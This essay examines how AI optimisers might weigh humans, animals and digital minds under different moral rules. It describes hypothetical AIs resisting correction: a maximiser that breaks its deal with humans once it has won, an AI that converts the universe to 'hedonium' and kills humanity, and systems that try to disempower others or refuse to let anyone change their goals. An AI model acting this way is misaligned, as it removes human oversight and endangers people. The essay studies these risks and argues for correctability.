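Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human perspective, giving humans 0.01 per cent of resources and digital minds the rest (C) might be more than 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything (A), because digital minds would make the world much richer. This depends on how much there is to divide. A 0.01 per cent share of the resources that now support 8 billion people would support only 800,000, while the same share of a hundred billion galaxies would be ten million galaxies.

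Policy C produces almost as much total welfare as B, falling short by 119 units, but the total-maximiser would still choose B because it always picks the higher total, however small the gain. Under Hong's Group Prioritarianism, by contrast, giving humans a share raises the score, because the first resources a group receives count for so much.

A total-maximiser could have a reason to offer humans a share if it might otherwise lose. Suppose that without a deal there will be a struggle, ending in A if humans win and B if the maximiser wins. With the figures in the table, the maximiser prefers a guaranteed C whenever its chance of losing is above 1 in 10,000. Humans would usually want the deal too. But once the maximiser has won, it can no longer lose, and it gains 119 units by breaking its promise.

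Shulman and Bostrom think keeping the bargain afterwards is the harder part. They suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would build the same wish into their successors. They point out that societies already protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. Some people will object to engineering a mind to accept its neighbours' privileges. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results. This answer is workable, but minds built this way would value the agreement for its own sake, so they would not be total-maximisers.

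### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom had proposed a much smaller share in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Haggstrom (2014) quotes and criticises in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to do what is morally right. It finds that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

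Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and animals. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, so the AI would lose only a small fraction of the good it could achieve. He is inclined to prefer this option, and says the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but doesn't think it is compatible with taking the moral theory so seriously. He argues that the other galaxies are irrelevant, because whoever chooses the preserve affects only what happens in the Milky Way. The choice might mean that 10^24 beings thrive here instead of 10^45 even happier ones. If the theory is true, this would be far worse than every other immoral act in history. Haggstrom compares defending the choice on the grounds that the Milky Way is a small fraction of the universe with excusing a murder because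 7 billion other people are still alive.

He is right about the total view, which counts the missing 10^45 lives in full however many others there are. *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), an online reading-group discussion, includes a reply on other grounds, that we might be wrong about morality and that people may be more likely to build a safe AI if they can expect to keep something for themselves. A total utilitarian can use the second point. The preserve uses a hundred-billionth of the total, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by slightly more than one in a hundred billion. But like the deal over policy C, this argument gives the AI no reason to leave the galaxy alone after it has succeeded.

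The same reply suggests that in an infinite universe, one galaxy might make no difference to the total. Another participant objected that no finite action would then matter. A third pointed out that some moral views conflict even across separate galaxies. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering would still object if humans used their galaxy for lives of noble struggle. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise partly addresses this by including measures against the mass production of misery.

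### The dispute over *Suicidal Compassion*

In his September 2026 AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards total utilitarianism, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. He calls their influence an insider threat, and thinks it may make sense for the US government to block it once AI can do more of the research itself.

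Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from "accelerationists", who welcome AI successors because they value intelligence or see succession as the next stage of evolution. He considers utilitarians more dangerous, because their view seems more common among leaders of AI companies and sounds compassionate.

His evidence varies in strength. The AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and someone can believe that AI will be morally superior without wanting to maximise total welfare. The AI researcher David Krueger also told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.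 But he said they see this as the natural next step in evolution, which fits Hendrycks's accelerationists better than his utilitarians.

Hendrycks also lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect senior staff at AI companies, especially Anthropic, with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. People may have met these ideas through such ties, but that doesn't show whether they would accept extinction. More directly, he cites Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single person, not with democracy.

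In the paper central to the charge, Shulman and Bostrom say that from a simple utilitarian perspective, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish when we are no longer useful. But they present this as an implication of one theory. They recommend a world in which both populations flourish, and defend that compromise whether or not it is best according to fundamental moral theory. Hendrycks compares the human share to life in a terrarium and says that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. This follows from the arithmetic for a strict total-maximiser choosing between A and B, but as a prediction about particular people it needs evidence of what they would do, and he offers little.

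Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the company employees he names endorse extinction, and makes the weaker claim that they might accept a risk of it. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of AI, and utilitarians releasing their AIs anyway because they think obeying the vote would sacrifice too much future welfare.

The theory has extreme implications here. Suppose human control guarantees a future worth 1, while handing over control might lead to a future worth 120 but would otherwise leave an empty world worth 0. Maximising the expected total means handing over control if the chance of success is above 1 in 120, even with a 99 per cent chance that everyone dies and no successors replace them.

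In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion of the essay on an effective altruism forum, one commenter replied that a utilitarian can still want humans to survive and stay in control. AIs might have no welfare or be miserable. If the handover were as likely to produce a future worth −120 as one worth 120, its expected value would be zero and human control would be better. A 10 per cent chance of bliss and a 9 per cent chance of misery would narrowly favour the handover again. Utilitarians also have a reason to wait, since humans could still create happy AIs later, while extinction is permanent. That reason weakens as utilitarians become more confident about what AIs feel, and it doesn't apply to a vote that would put humans in charge forever.

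The commenter added that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction, which is better evidence of their intentions than a deduction from a theory many of them only partly accept. The person who started the discussion also rejected Hendrycks's conclusions, but thought the essay was well-informed and wanted effective altruists to have an answer ready.

The same commenter accused Hendrycks of assuming that impartiality is wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and noted that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Self-interest is a reason to be cautious about our intuitions, as Sebo argued about ants. But ending slavery required slave owners to give up power over other people, whereas replacement could kill humans.

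Another participant argued that even someone who wants happy AI successors should not rush to build a superintelligence, because an AI pursuing the wrong goals might produce no welfare for anyone. Someone replied that an AI that aimed to maximise its own well-being might succeed and still wipe out humans.

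## Whether combining several rules prevents extreme outcomes

Every rule described so far leads to some outcome that most people would reject, so a designer may not want to rely on any one of them. The designer could instead give an optimiser several rules and a credence in each, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the rule is to be right. People torn between moral views often choose a moderate option. An optimiser might or might not do the same, depending on how it combines the rules.

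In this section, moral weight means moral status. Each rule assigns a status of 1 to the beings it counts and 0 to the rest. The welfare figures reflect differences in capacity for welfare.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known method for combining rules treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each rule gives every option a score, which philosophers call the option's choiceworthiness. The system multiplies each score by its credence in the rule, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this method in their book *Moral Uncertainty*.

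The table applies it to three worlds that an optimiser could create with a million units of resources. As before, a human has a welfare of 100 and needs 100 units, and a hen has a welfare of 10 and needs 1. An ant has a welfare of 0.001 and needs 0.00001 units. The worlds therefore contain 10,000 humans, a million hens or 100 billion ants. Scores are in millions.

| Rule | Credence | All humans | All hens | All ants |
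|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, humans only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total welfare, all species | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Critical level of 30, all species | 0.1 | 0.7 | −20 | About −3 million |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.97 | 2 | About −300,000 |

The optimiser fills the world with hens, although none of the three rules ranks that outcome first. The human-only rule has half the credence but little influence, because its scores for different worlds differ by only 1 million.

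Combining the rules' scores still favors putting all resources into a single best use rather than a mix of species, because the combined score grows in proportion to resources, as each rule's own score does. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, likewise find that combining scores this way tends to favor extreme options over compromises.

The table also assumes that all three rules use the same unit, and without that assumption the two-envelopes problem returns.

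### Fanaticism

Suppose the credence in the critical-level rule falls to one in 10,000, and the other two rules split the rest equally. The ant world scores about −250 million and the hen world about 5 million, so the optimiser still chooses hens over ants, because of a rule it considers almost certainly wrong. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and it can equally work against humans. Under a rule that counts individuals equally, ants are worth 10 million times as much as humans per unit of resources. A credence of just over one in 10 million in that rule would be enough for the optimiser to replace us, even if every other rule counted only humans.

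Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering, because there are so many of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say her behaviour arguably seems inappropriate, but they aren't certain that such fanaticism is a mistake.

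Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define fanaticism precisely in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. A method is k-fanatical if, whatever rules and options we start with, someone could add new rules with a combined credence of at most k that dictate the final ranking, although the original rules alone would rank the options differently. A method that is k-fanatical for every k, however small, is "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager.

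Maximising expected choiceworthiness is provably Pascalian, meaning that a rule with very low credence can decide the outcome if it assigns high enough stakes. In one example, a firefighting robot can save one person it can see, or open a door behind which there may be four people or nobody. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian rule and 0.01 in a duty-based rule. Under the utilitarian rule, opening the door is slightly better, at −1 against −2 for saving the visible person. Under the duty-based rule, opening the door scores −10,000 and saving the visible person −1,000. The expected scores are about −101 for the door and −12 for the visible person, so the robot saves the visible person, as the duty-based rule recommends.

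They also examine three alternatives:

- Maximin picks the option whose lowest score under any rule is highest. It ignores credence altogether, and is also Pascalian.
- The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a credence of k at each end, before adding up the rest. It resists rules with a combined credence of k or less, but not more.
- The median takes the score in the middle, with at most half the credence above it and half below. It is never fanatical, but any rule with a credence above 0.5 decides everything.

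None of these makes the optimiser in the first table moderate. With the original credences and k at 0.1, the trimmed mean removes the critical-level rule, which was the only thing preventing an all-ant world, so the optimiser fills the world with ants. Under the median or maximin, it chooses humans. But if the credence in the all-species rule rises from 0.4 to 0.51, the optimiser using the median switches from all humans to all ants. Under maximin, it would choose an empty world if the designer added a rule that counts only suffering, even with a credence of one in a billion, because any world with suffering would score below zero on that rule.

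These methods also do not address factual doubts. The woman who worries about insects might be certain that all suffering matters and doubt only whether insects can suffer. A single rule would then lead her to the same choice, as in Sebo's "Pascal's bugging", and the methods would have no second rule to trim.

### Putting the rules on the same scale

A designer could instead rescale the rules' scores so that no rule has higher stakes than the others. One way is to score each rule's worst option 0 and its best option 1, as in the elephant example. Another is to give every rule's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

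The result can then depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is torn between a rule that counts all species and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
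| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the rules equal credence and rescales each rule's scores to run from 0 to 1. Without the rat experiments, eradicating the disease wins with 0.70, and the other two applications score 0.50 each. Including the experiments widens the range of scores under the all-species rule so much that, after rescaling, the differences between the other applications nearly vanish. Cash then wins by 0.93 to 0.91, although it does less for animals.

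An optimiser can do far worse things to animals than Abdullah can, so this effect could leave the all-species rule with almost no influence on choices between ordinary options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale using only options that cannot be made better according to one rule without becoming worse according to another. This would exclude the rat experiments.

### A parliament of rules

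Tomasik prefers a moral parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested, and Newberry and Ord work out how it could vote. Each rule has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

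In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to a rule that counts only human welfare, 30 per cent to one that counts vertebrates, 10 per cent to one that counts all animals and 20 per cent to a ban on pork. She would choose the pork pie if she followed the most likely rule, and the clams if she picked the meal most likely to be permissible. The parliament would probably choose the curry, which few delegates like best but none strongly oppose.

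An optimiser may have no option like the curry. Suppose it has a fixed supply of energy and is unsure whether to count only humans, only vertebrates or all animals, with credences of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. By the earlier estimates, a chicken yields 4.8 times as much welfare per watt as a human, and a bee yields 1,700 times as much. The table shows the share of energy each kind of being receives.

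| Method | Humans (%) | Chickens (%) | Bees (%) | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0 | 0 | 100 | The all-animal rule's high stakes |
| Median | 0 | 100 | 0 | The vertebrate rule, whose score is never the highest or lowest |
| Rescaling from 0 to 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Mainly the human-only rule's credence |
| Parliament | 100 | 0 | 0 | The largest group of delegates |
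| Nash bargaining, starting from an empty world | About 50 | About 25 | About 25 | Credence, and what happens without a deal |
| Dividing resources by credence | 40 | 35 | 25 | Credence |

Newberry and Ord's parliament encourages compromise only when a good one exists. Here it gives humans everything because the delegates cannot find a deal they all prefer to the lottery. Each rule's score is proportional to resources, so a 40 per cent chance of getting all the energy is worth as much to the human-only delegates as a guaranteed 40 per cent of it. All the delegates therefore vote for their own favourite, and the largest group wins.

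Majority voting among the delegates can also produce inconsistent rankings. With three equal groups, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that any method that avoids fanaticism must either produce such inconsistencies or be too timid, ruling out a tiny extra risk even for an enormous gain.

### Nash bargaining

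Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a standard formula from bargaining theory. For each rule, the system works out how much an option gains, by that rule's measure, over the disagreement point, which is the outcome if there is no deal. It raises each gain to the power of the system's credence in that rule, multiplies the results together and chooses the option with the largest product.

The formula multiplies the rules' gains, so a zero gain for any rule makes the product zero, and the formula avoids such outcomes. In the energy example, humans receive more than the human-only rule's 40 per cent because the other two rules also count human welfare.

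These shares depend heavily on the disagreement point. If the alternative to a deal is a lottery with chances equal to the credences, the division changes to 40, 35 and 25 per cent. If the alternative is a world of bees, the bees keep everything, because any other division would be worse according to the all-animal rule. Real negotiators can often tell what will happen if talks fail, but no actual negotiation takes place between the rules, so the designer has to choose the disagreement point.

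Nash bargaining also doesn't guarantee that humans survive. In this example, giving humans half the energy scores the same under Nash bargaining as giving them a 50 per cent chance of all of it, with chickens and bees sharing the other 50 per cent chance. A designer who wants humans to survive would have to rule out such gambles separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this tie against the method and tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

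They also find that the result depends on whether the system settles questions separately or together. Suppose someone must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. One rule puts most of its weight on the money question, and the other on the killing question. If the rules have equal credence and the bargaining covers each question separately, the method recommends a coin toss for each. If the bargaining covers both together, the method can follow each rule on the question that matters most under that rule. An optimiser might similarly reach different results depending on whether it divides up planets one at a time or all at once.

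Many people find this kind of compromise attractive. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to pick the best compromise between health policies that helped three groups to different degrees. When the policy with the largest total benefit was not the one ranked highest by the Nash formula, people strongly preferred the Nash policy. But all the groups were human, and the word "compromise" may have encouraged even-handed answers.

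### Dividing resources and trading

A simpler approach gives each rule its own budget. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor is torn between global health and long-term future charities, and under one proposal she gives 60 per cent of her donations to global health. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) allows bargaining between the rules after the shares are assigned. High stakes can't enlarge a rule's budget, so separate budgets are the clearest protection against fanaticism. In the energy example, they guarantee humans 40 per cent as long as the credences stay the same.

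Trade could then make the division better for everyone. In *Moral Trade*, Ord describes exchanges that people with different moral views each think make the world better. For example, someone who cares most about animals might give to an anti-poverty charity if someone who cares most about poverty becomes vegetarian.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that compromise is likely to bring large gains when the parties want different things, or when one party is easily satisfied. If most people care little about digital minds but could cheaply improve those minds' lives, a minority who care more could pay them to do it. Some resources can also serve two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society of beings who have both.

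Trade achieves much less between rules that treat value as growing in constant proportion to resources, because each rule usually has a different best use for those resources. In the energy example, no trade can improve on the 40, 35 and 25 per cent division by the standards of all three rules. The rules most likely to produce extreme outcomes are therefore the hardest to reconcile by trade.

Bargaining can also make things worse. Forethought imagines that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought suggests trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

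Many people may also want the same thing but leave others to pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives ending factory farming as an example of something people might value for moral reasons. Suppose a million people each value a dollar spent on ending it a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on themselves. Acting alone, they all keep their money. If they agree to give a dollar each, everyone gets something they value at 1,000 dollars. An AI that helped people make such agreements could do a lot for hens even if it gave hens no moral weight of their own.

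### Leaving some outcomes unranked

All these methods are still meant to find a best option. Eckersley argued that a powerful system should not maximise one exact score, and he thinks combining the rules through a parliament doesn't escape the impossibility theorems. He suggests building in uncertainty, either with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or by giving the probability that one outcome is better than another.

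He proves that the second approach needs a minimum amount of doubt. The proof of the Repugnant Conclusion in the first section uses four comparisons that each seem right, but in any consistent ranking at least one of them must be wrong. Their probabilities of being wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one comparison must have a 25 per cent or greater probability of being wrong. With n comparisons, that minimum is 1/n.

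A simple partial ordering would rank one world above another only if no rule ranked them the other way. Applied to the first table, it would leave the human and hen worlds unranked, so the optimiser would have no reason to replace either with the other. The optimiser would still prefer the human world to an empty one, because all three rules rank it higher. Adding a rule that counts only suffering would leave that pair unranked too.

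Eckersley lists several things a system could do when it faces such a pair. Besides waiting, asking a human or choosing at random, it could look for a clearly better option, treat the two as equally good or do research to break the tie. If it can estimate how likely each option is to be best, it could take the likeliest one when its lead is large enough, and otherwise ask for supervision. Under the credences in the first table, the human world has a 0.6 probability of being better than the hen world. A system that needed a lead of 0.3 to act would ask for supervision.

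When the proposal leaves two options unranked, an AI that chose between them at random could still end humanity, and one that treated them as equal would let any small advantage decide. How cautious the proposal is therefore depends on what the AI is instructed to do in these cases.

Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with exact, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain goals will try to disempower only agents that threaten a wide range of goals. If the first claim is right, it also applies to a system that maximises expected choiceworthiness with fixed credences. Such a system has one exact score to maximise and no reason to let anyone change its credences, even though those credences represent moral uncertainty.

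### Keeping the system correctable

This is an argument for ensuring that people can correct the system until they understand the weights better. Replacing a species may be impossible to undo, while waiting usually leaves the choice open. If the future could last a million years, ten years of research would take 0.001 per cent of it. Given the credences in the first table, choosing either humans or hens now would carry at least a 40 per cent chance of choosing the worse option.

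However, research might not settle the question. Forethought argues that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent advisers could still reach very different views, because they start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. Eckersley warns that human supervisors often miss important ethical principles, and that a series of reasonable-looking decisions can lead to a bad outcome.

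The strongest objection is that waiting harms animals. Forethought estimates that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which comes to 730 billion over ten years. Many human groups won better treatment by organising, striking or speaking up for themselves, which chickens cannot do. A partial ordering could even help to keep the farms open. If closing them made meat more expensive, the human-only rule might count closure as a loss and the all-species rule might count it as a gain, so neither closing the farms nor keeping them open would rank higher.

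A correctable system can still act, though. People could reopen a farm if closing it proved to be a mistake, but they might never be able to bring back a population that the system had replaced. A designer could therefore require much less agreement for reversible changes than for irreversible ones. The system could then act early on cages while delaying any decision about which species should fill the world. This approach would still depend on supervisors being willing to act, and many of them would belong to the societies that run the farms.

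Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would rather give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, once those AIs are aligned and well tested. This could help animals sooner if the AIs reasoned well. But if they concluded that hens or bees should replace humans, people would still need the power to stop them.

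Keeping more than one system might provide another check. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a Forethought paper quoted in a forum discussion, suggests that even two alternative systems might allow comparison and moral trade. A commenter replies that rival systems might also go to war, threaten each other or waste resources racing to expand. The commenter would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence aligned to "the good". That would remove the rivalry, but the two countries would first have to agree on what "the good" includes.

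## How current AI systems weigh humans, animals and AIs

Today's language models learn from large amounts of human writing, and further training shapes how they answer. No one gives them a table of moral weights, but their choices can imply such weights. A weight inferred from those choices may reflect a being's capacity for welfare, its moral status or both. It may also reflect unrelated factors, such as how many years a rescued person has left to live.

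### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no clear preference often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

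They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is:

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ uses the normal distribution to turn the gap between the two outcomes into a probability. If the average is 1 for x and 0 for y, and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern better. The largest had circular preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) less than 1 per cent of the time.

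To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N in each group and fitted a curve:

utility of N lives = a·ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives had the same utility as one atheist life. Its own well-being also ranked above that of a middle-class American in its preferences, and the well-being of other AIs ranked above that of some humans. Asking GPT-4o directly about such preferences may produce a denial. Mazeika and colleagues list animal species among the goods their method can compare, but the rates they highlight are for nationalities, religions, particular people and AIs.

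An exchange rate, even an accurate one, isn't enough to predict whom a model would create. Suppose an optimiser could choose how many members of two groups exist, and maximised the sum of their curves. It would give each group a share of the resources proportional to its a, regardless of b. If Americans and Japanese had the same a, each group would get half, despite the ten-to-one rate. The forced choices don't test whether a model would add the curves this way, because each option concerns only one group.

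### Whether the rates are stable

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with different labels for the options and in the middle of long software logs. The rankings stayed very similar for GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

An exchange rate can change substantially while the overall ranking of 500 outcomes stays nearly the same. If a is 0.5 for both groups, a ten-to-one rate corresponds to a gap of 1.15 between their values of b. If a new wording widened that gap by 0.35, a small change given that utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3, the rate would double to twenty to one. Narrowing the gap by 0.35 would halve the rate to five to one.

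Forcing a choice can also create a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise express. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers asked 24 models directly about their preferences and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference by averaging over both orders of the options. But "depends" can mean that the question leaves out something important, or that the model wouldn't rank the two outcomes at all. Eckersley recommended that powerful systems leave some pairs unranked, and a test that accepts only "A" or "B" can't detect a model that does so.

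### Whether preferences affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven newer models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and policies. The animal outcomes included saving 60 giant pandas from dying. The utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

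The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the outcome at stake. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Wins for the first version (%) |
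|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2 |
| Strong appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8 |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or similar) | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not improve the models' work, but appealing to them to do well did, so they had room to improve.

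This is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility as a desire that drives everything a model does, but it doesn't show that the preferences have no effect. Mazeika and colleagues found that in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also discuss work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and what they refused to do.

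Survey answers and essays don't show how a very powerful optimiser would act. The models in these experiments can't decide which species will exist, and they may not believe that a sponsor will save anyone. A future system that plans over many years might act on preferences that don't affect how well a model writes an essay, or it might have preferences unlike those of any current model.

### What models say about animals

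*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpeciesismBench, a benchmark of 1,003 everyday remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a soft new pigskin jacket. On average, the 17 models tested identified 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist but rated only 34 per cent morally wrong. Llama 3.3 70B rated the most remarks wrong, at 53 per cent, and newer models did not rate more of them wrong overall. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rated 30, 19 and 21 per cent wrong. The models objected to fur far more often than to meat, a pattern similar to that among people in Western countries.

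Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked seven models questions that psychologists had asked people. When two boats were sinking and only one could be saved, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They favoured humans even more than adults in the earlier studies had. Read as a moral weight, this would value a pig at less than a hundredth of a human, whereas Rethink Priorities estimates a pig's capacity for welfare at about half a human's. Part of the difference could come from humans' longer lives or from the people who depend on them.

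The answers were quite different when the researchers specified each patient's mental abilities. In a choice between giving a life-saving medicine to a human or a chimpanzee, all seven models were indifferent if the two had equal abilities, and five favoured the chimpanzee if it had greater abilities. People had favoured the human in every case. The descriptions held capacity for suffering constant, so the models seem to be using something closer to Kagan's hierarchy of moral status than to how much each patient can suffer.

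Like Kagan's hierarchy, this pattern could rank more capable digital minds above humans. But Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that the models may have relied on mental ability because the questions mentioned it, as they might with any feature a question emphasised.

Arturs Kaņepājs and colleagues released another benchmark, AnimalHarmBench, in 2025 to test whether models' answers risk harm to animals. It is now called ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), according to *Assert, don't describe* (2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, describe a version with 26 questions, since expanded to 115. A second model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on up to 13 points, including whether the answer considers the number of animals affected, is cautious about unfamiliar beings that might be sentient, and avoids extending concern to things that clearly aren't.

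*Assert, don't describe* uses ANIMA questions with two possible answers. Both acknowledge the animals' welfare, but only one sides with the animals. This prevents a model from scoring well just because it knows the vocabulary. A high score still means that the model agrees with the designers' view of what animals deserve. Brazilek and Tidmarsh have not yet checked the marking against human experts.

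### What models do when animals are in the way

Two benchmarks from 2026 test how AI models act. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof.

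Claude Opus 4.8 avoided animal exploitation 64.7 per cent of the time, slightly below the 65 per cent expected from choosing at random. The other nine models did worse, down to 19 per cent for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The comparison with chance is somewhat unfair, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A model that gave no weight to animal welfare would therefore score below 65 per cent just by giving customers what they asked for.

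The researchers then instructed the models to work for a travel company that favours trips that are good for people, animals and places. All ten models improved, by 17 to 77 percentage points. The results also varied greatly between similar activities. The models avoided exploitation in 83 per cent of bookings for a dolphin swim in Hawaii but only 1 per cent for a marine park in Orlando. They did better on activities whose effects on animals had received more publicity, which suggests that they had learned about particular controversies more than they had learned to give weight to animals in general.

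*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models will give up fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it with no fuel penalty or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel. The models had plenty of fuel and avoided nearly every rock, since hitting one would have lost them 10 units, so they understood the choice.

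One version of the instructions based the crew's score partly on whether it behaved morally, without defining what that meant, and the other left morality out. The table shows how often eight models drove over an animal in the way.

| Model | With the moral criterion (%) | Without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 98.4 |
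| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100 |
| Mistral Small | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The moral criterion made little or no difference to the last two models, which don't reason before answering. When the researchers turned off reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, its rate with the moral criterion rose from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent.

Small changes in the instructions also affected how often the models drove over animals. Adding four points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals, raised the rate from about 3 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4 to 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The price of a detour had a weaker effect, with Sonnet 5 driving over 17 per cent of animals when it was 1 unit and 39 per cent when it was 8.

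It would therefore be misleading to say that one of these models gives a pig a particular weight. GPT-5.6 Terra would almost always spend 2 units to save an animal under one set of instructions and never under the other. The models may also treat the harvest as a game with no real victims, even though they are told to act as if it were real.

All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, and over boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. Jotautaitė and colleagues found the opposite tendency in conversation, where models often went along with statements about killing pigs, cows and chickens but nearly always rejected such statements about cats, dogs and dolphins. Cats and dogs are pets, so the two results could both be true. Neither result suggests that models weigh animals by what the animals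 can feel.

### What developers' rules say

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a written statement, published in January 2026, of how they should behave and why. Animal Ethics notes that it refers to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings". This phrase specifies which beings count, but not how much each one counts or how to add up their welfare.

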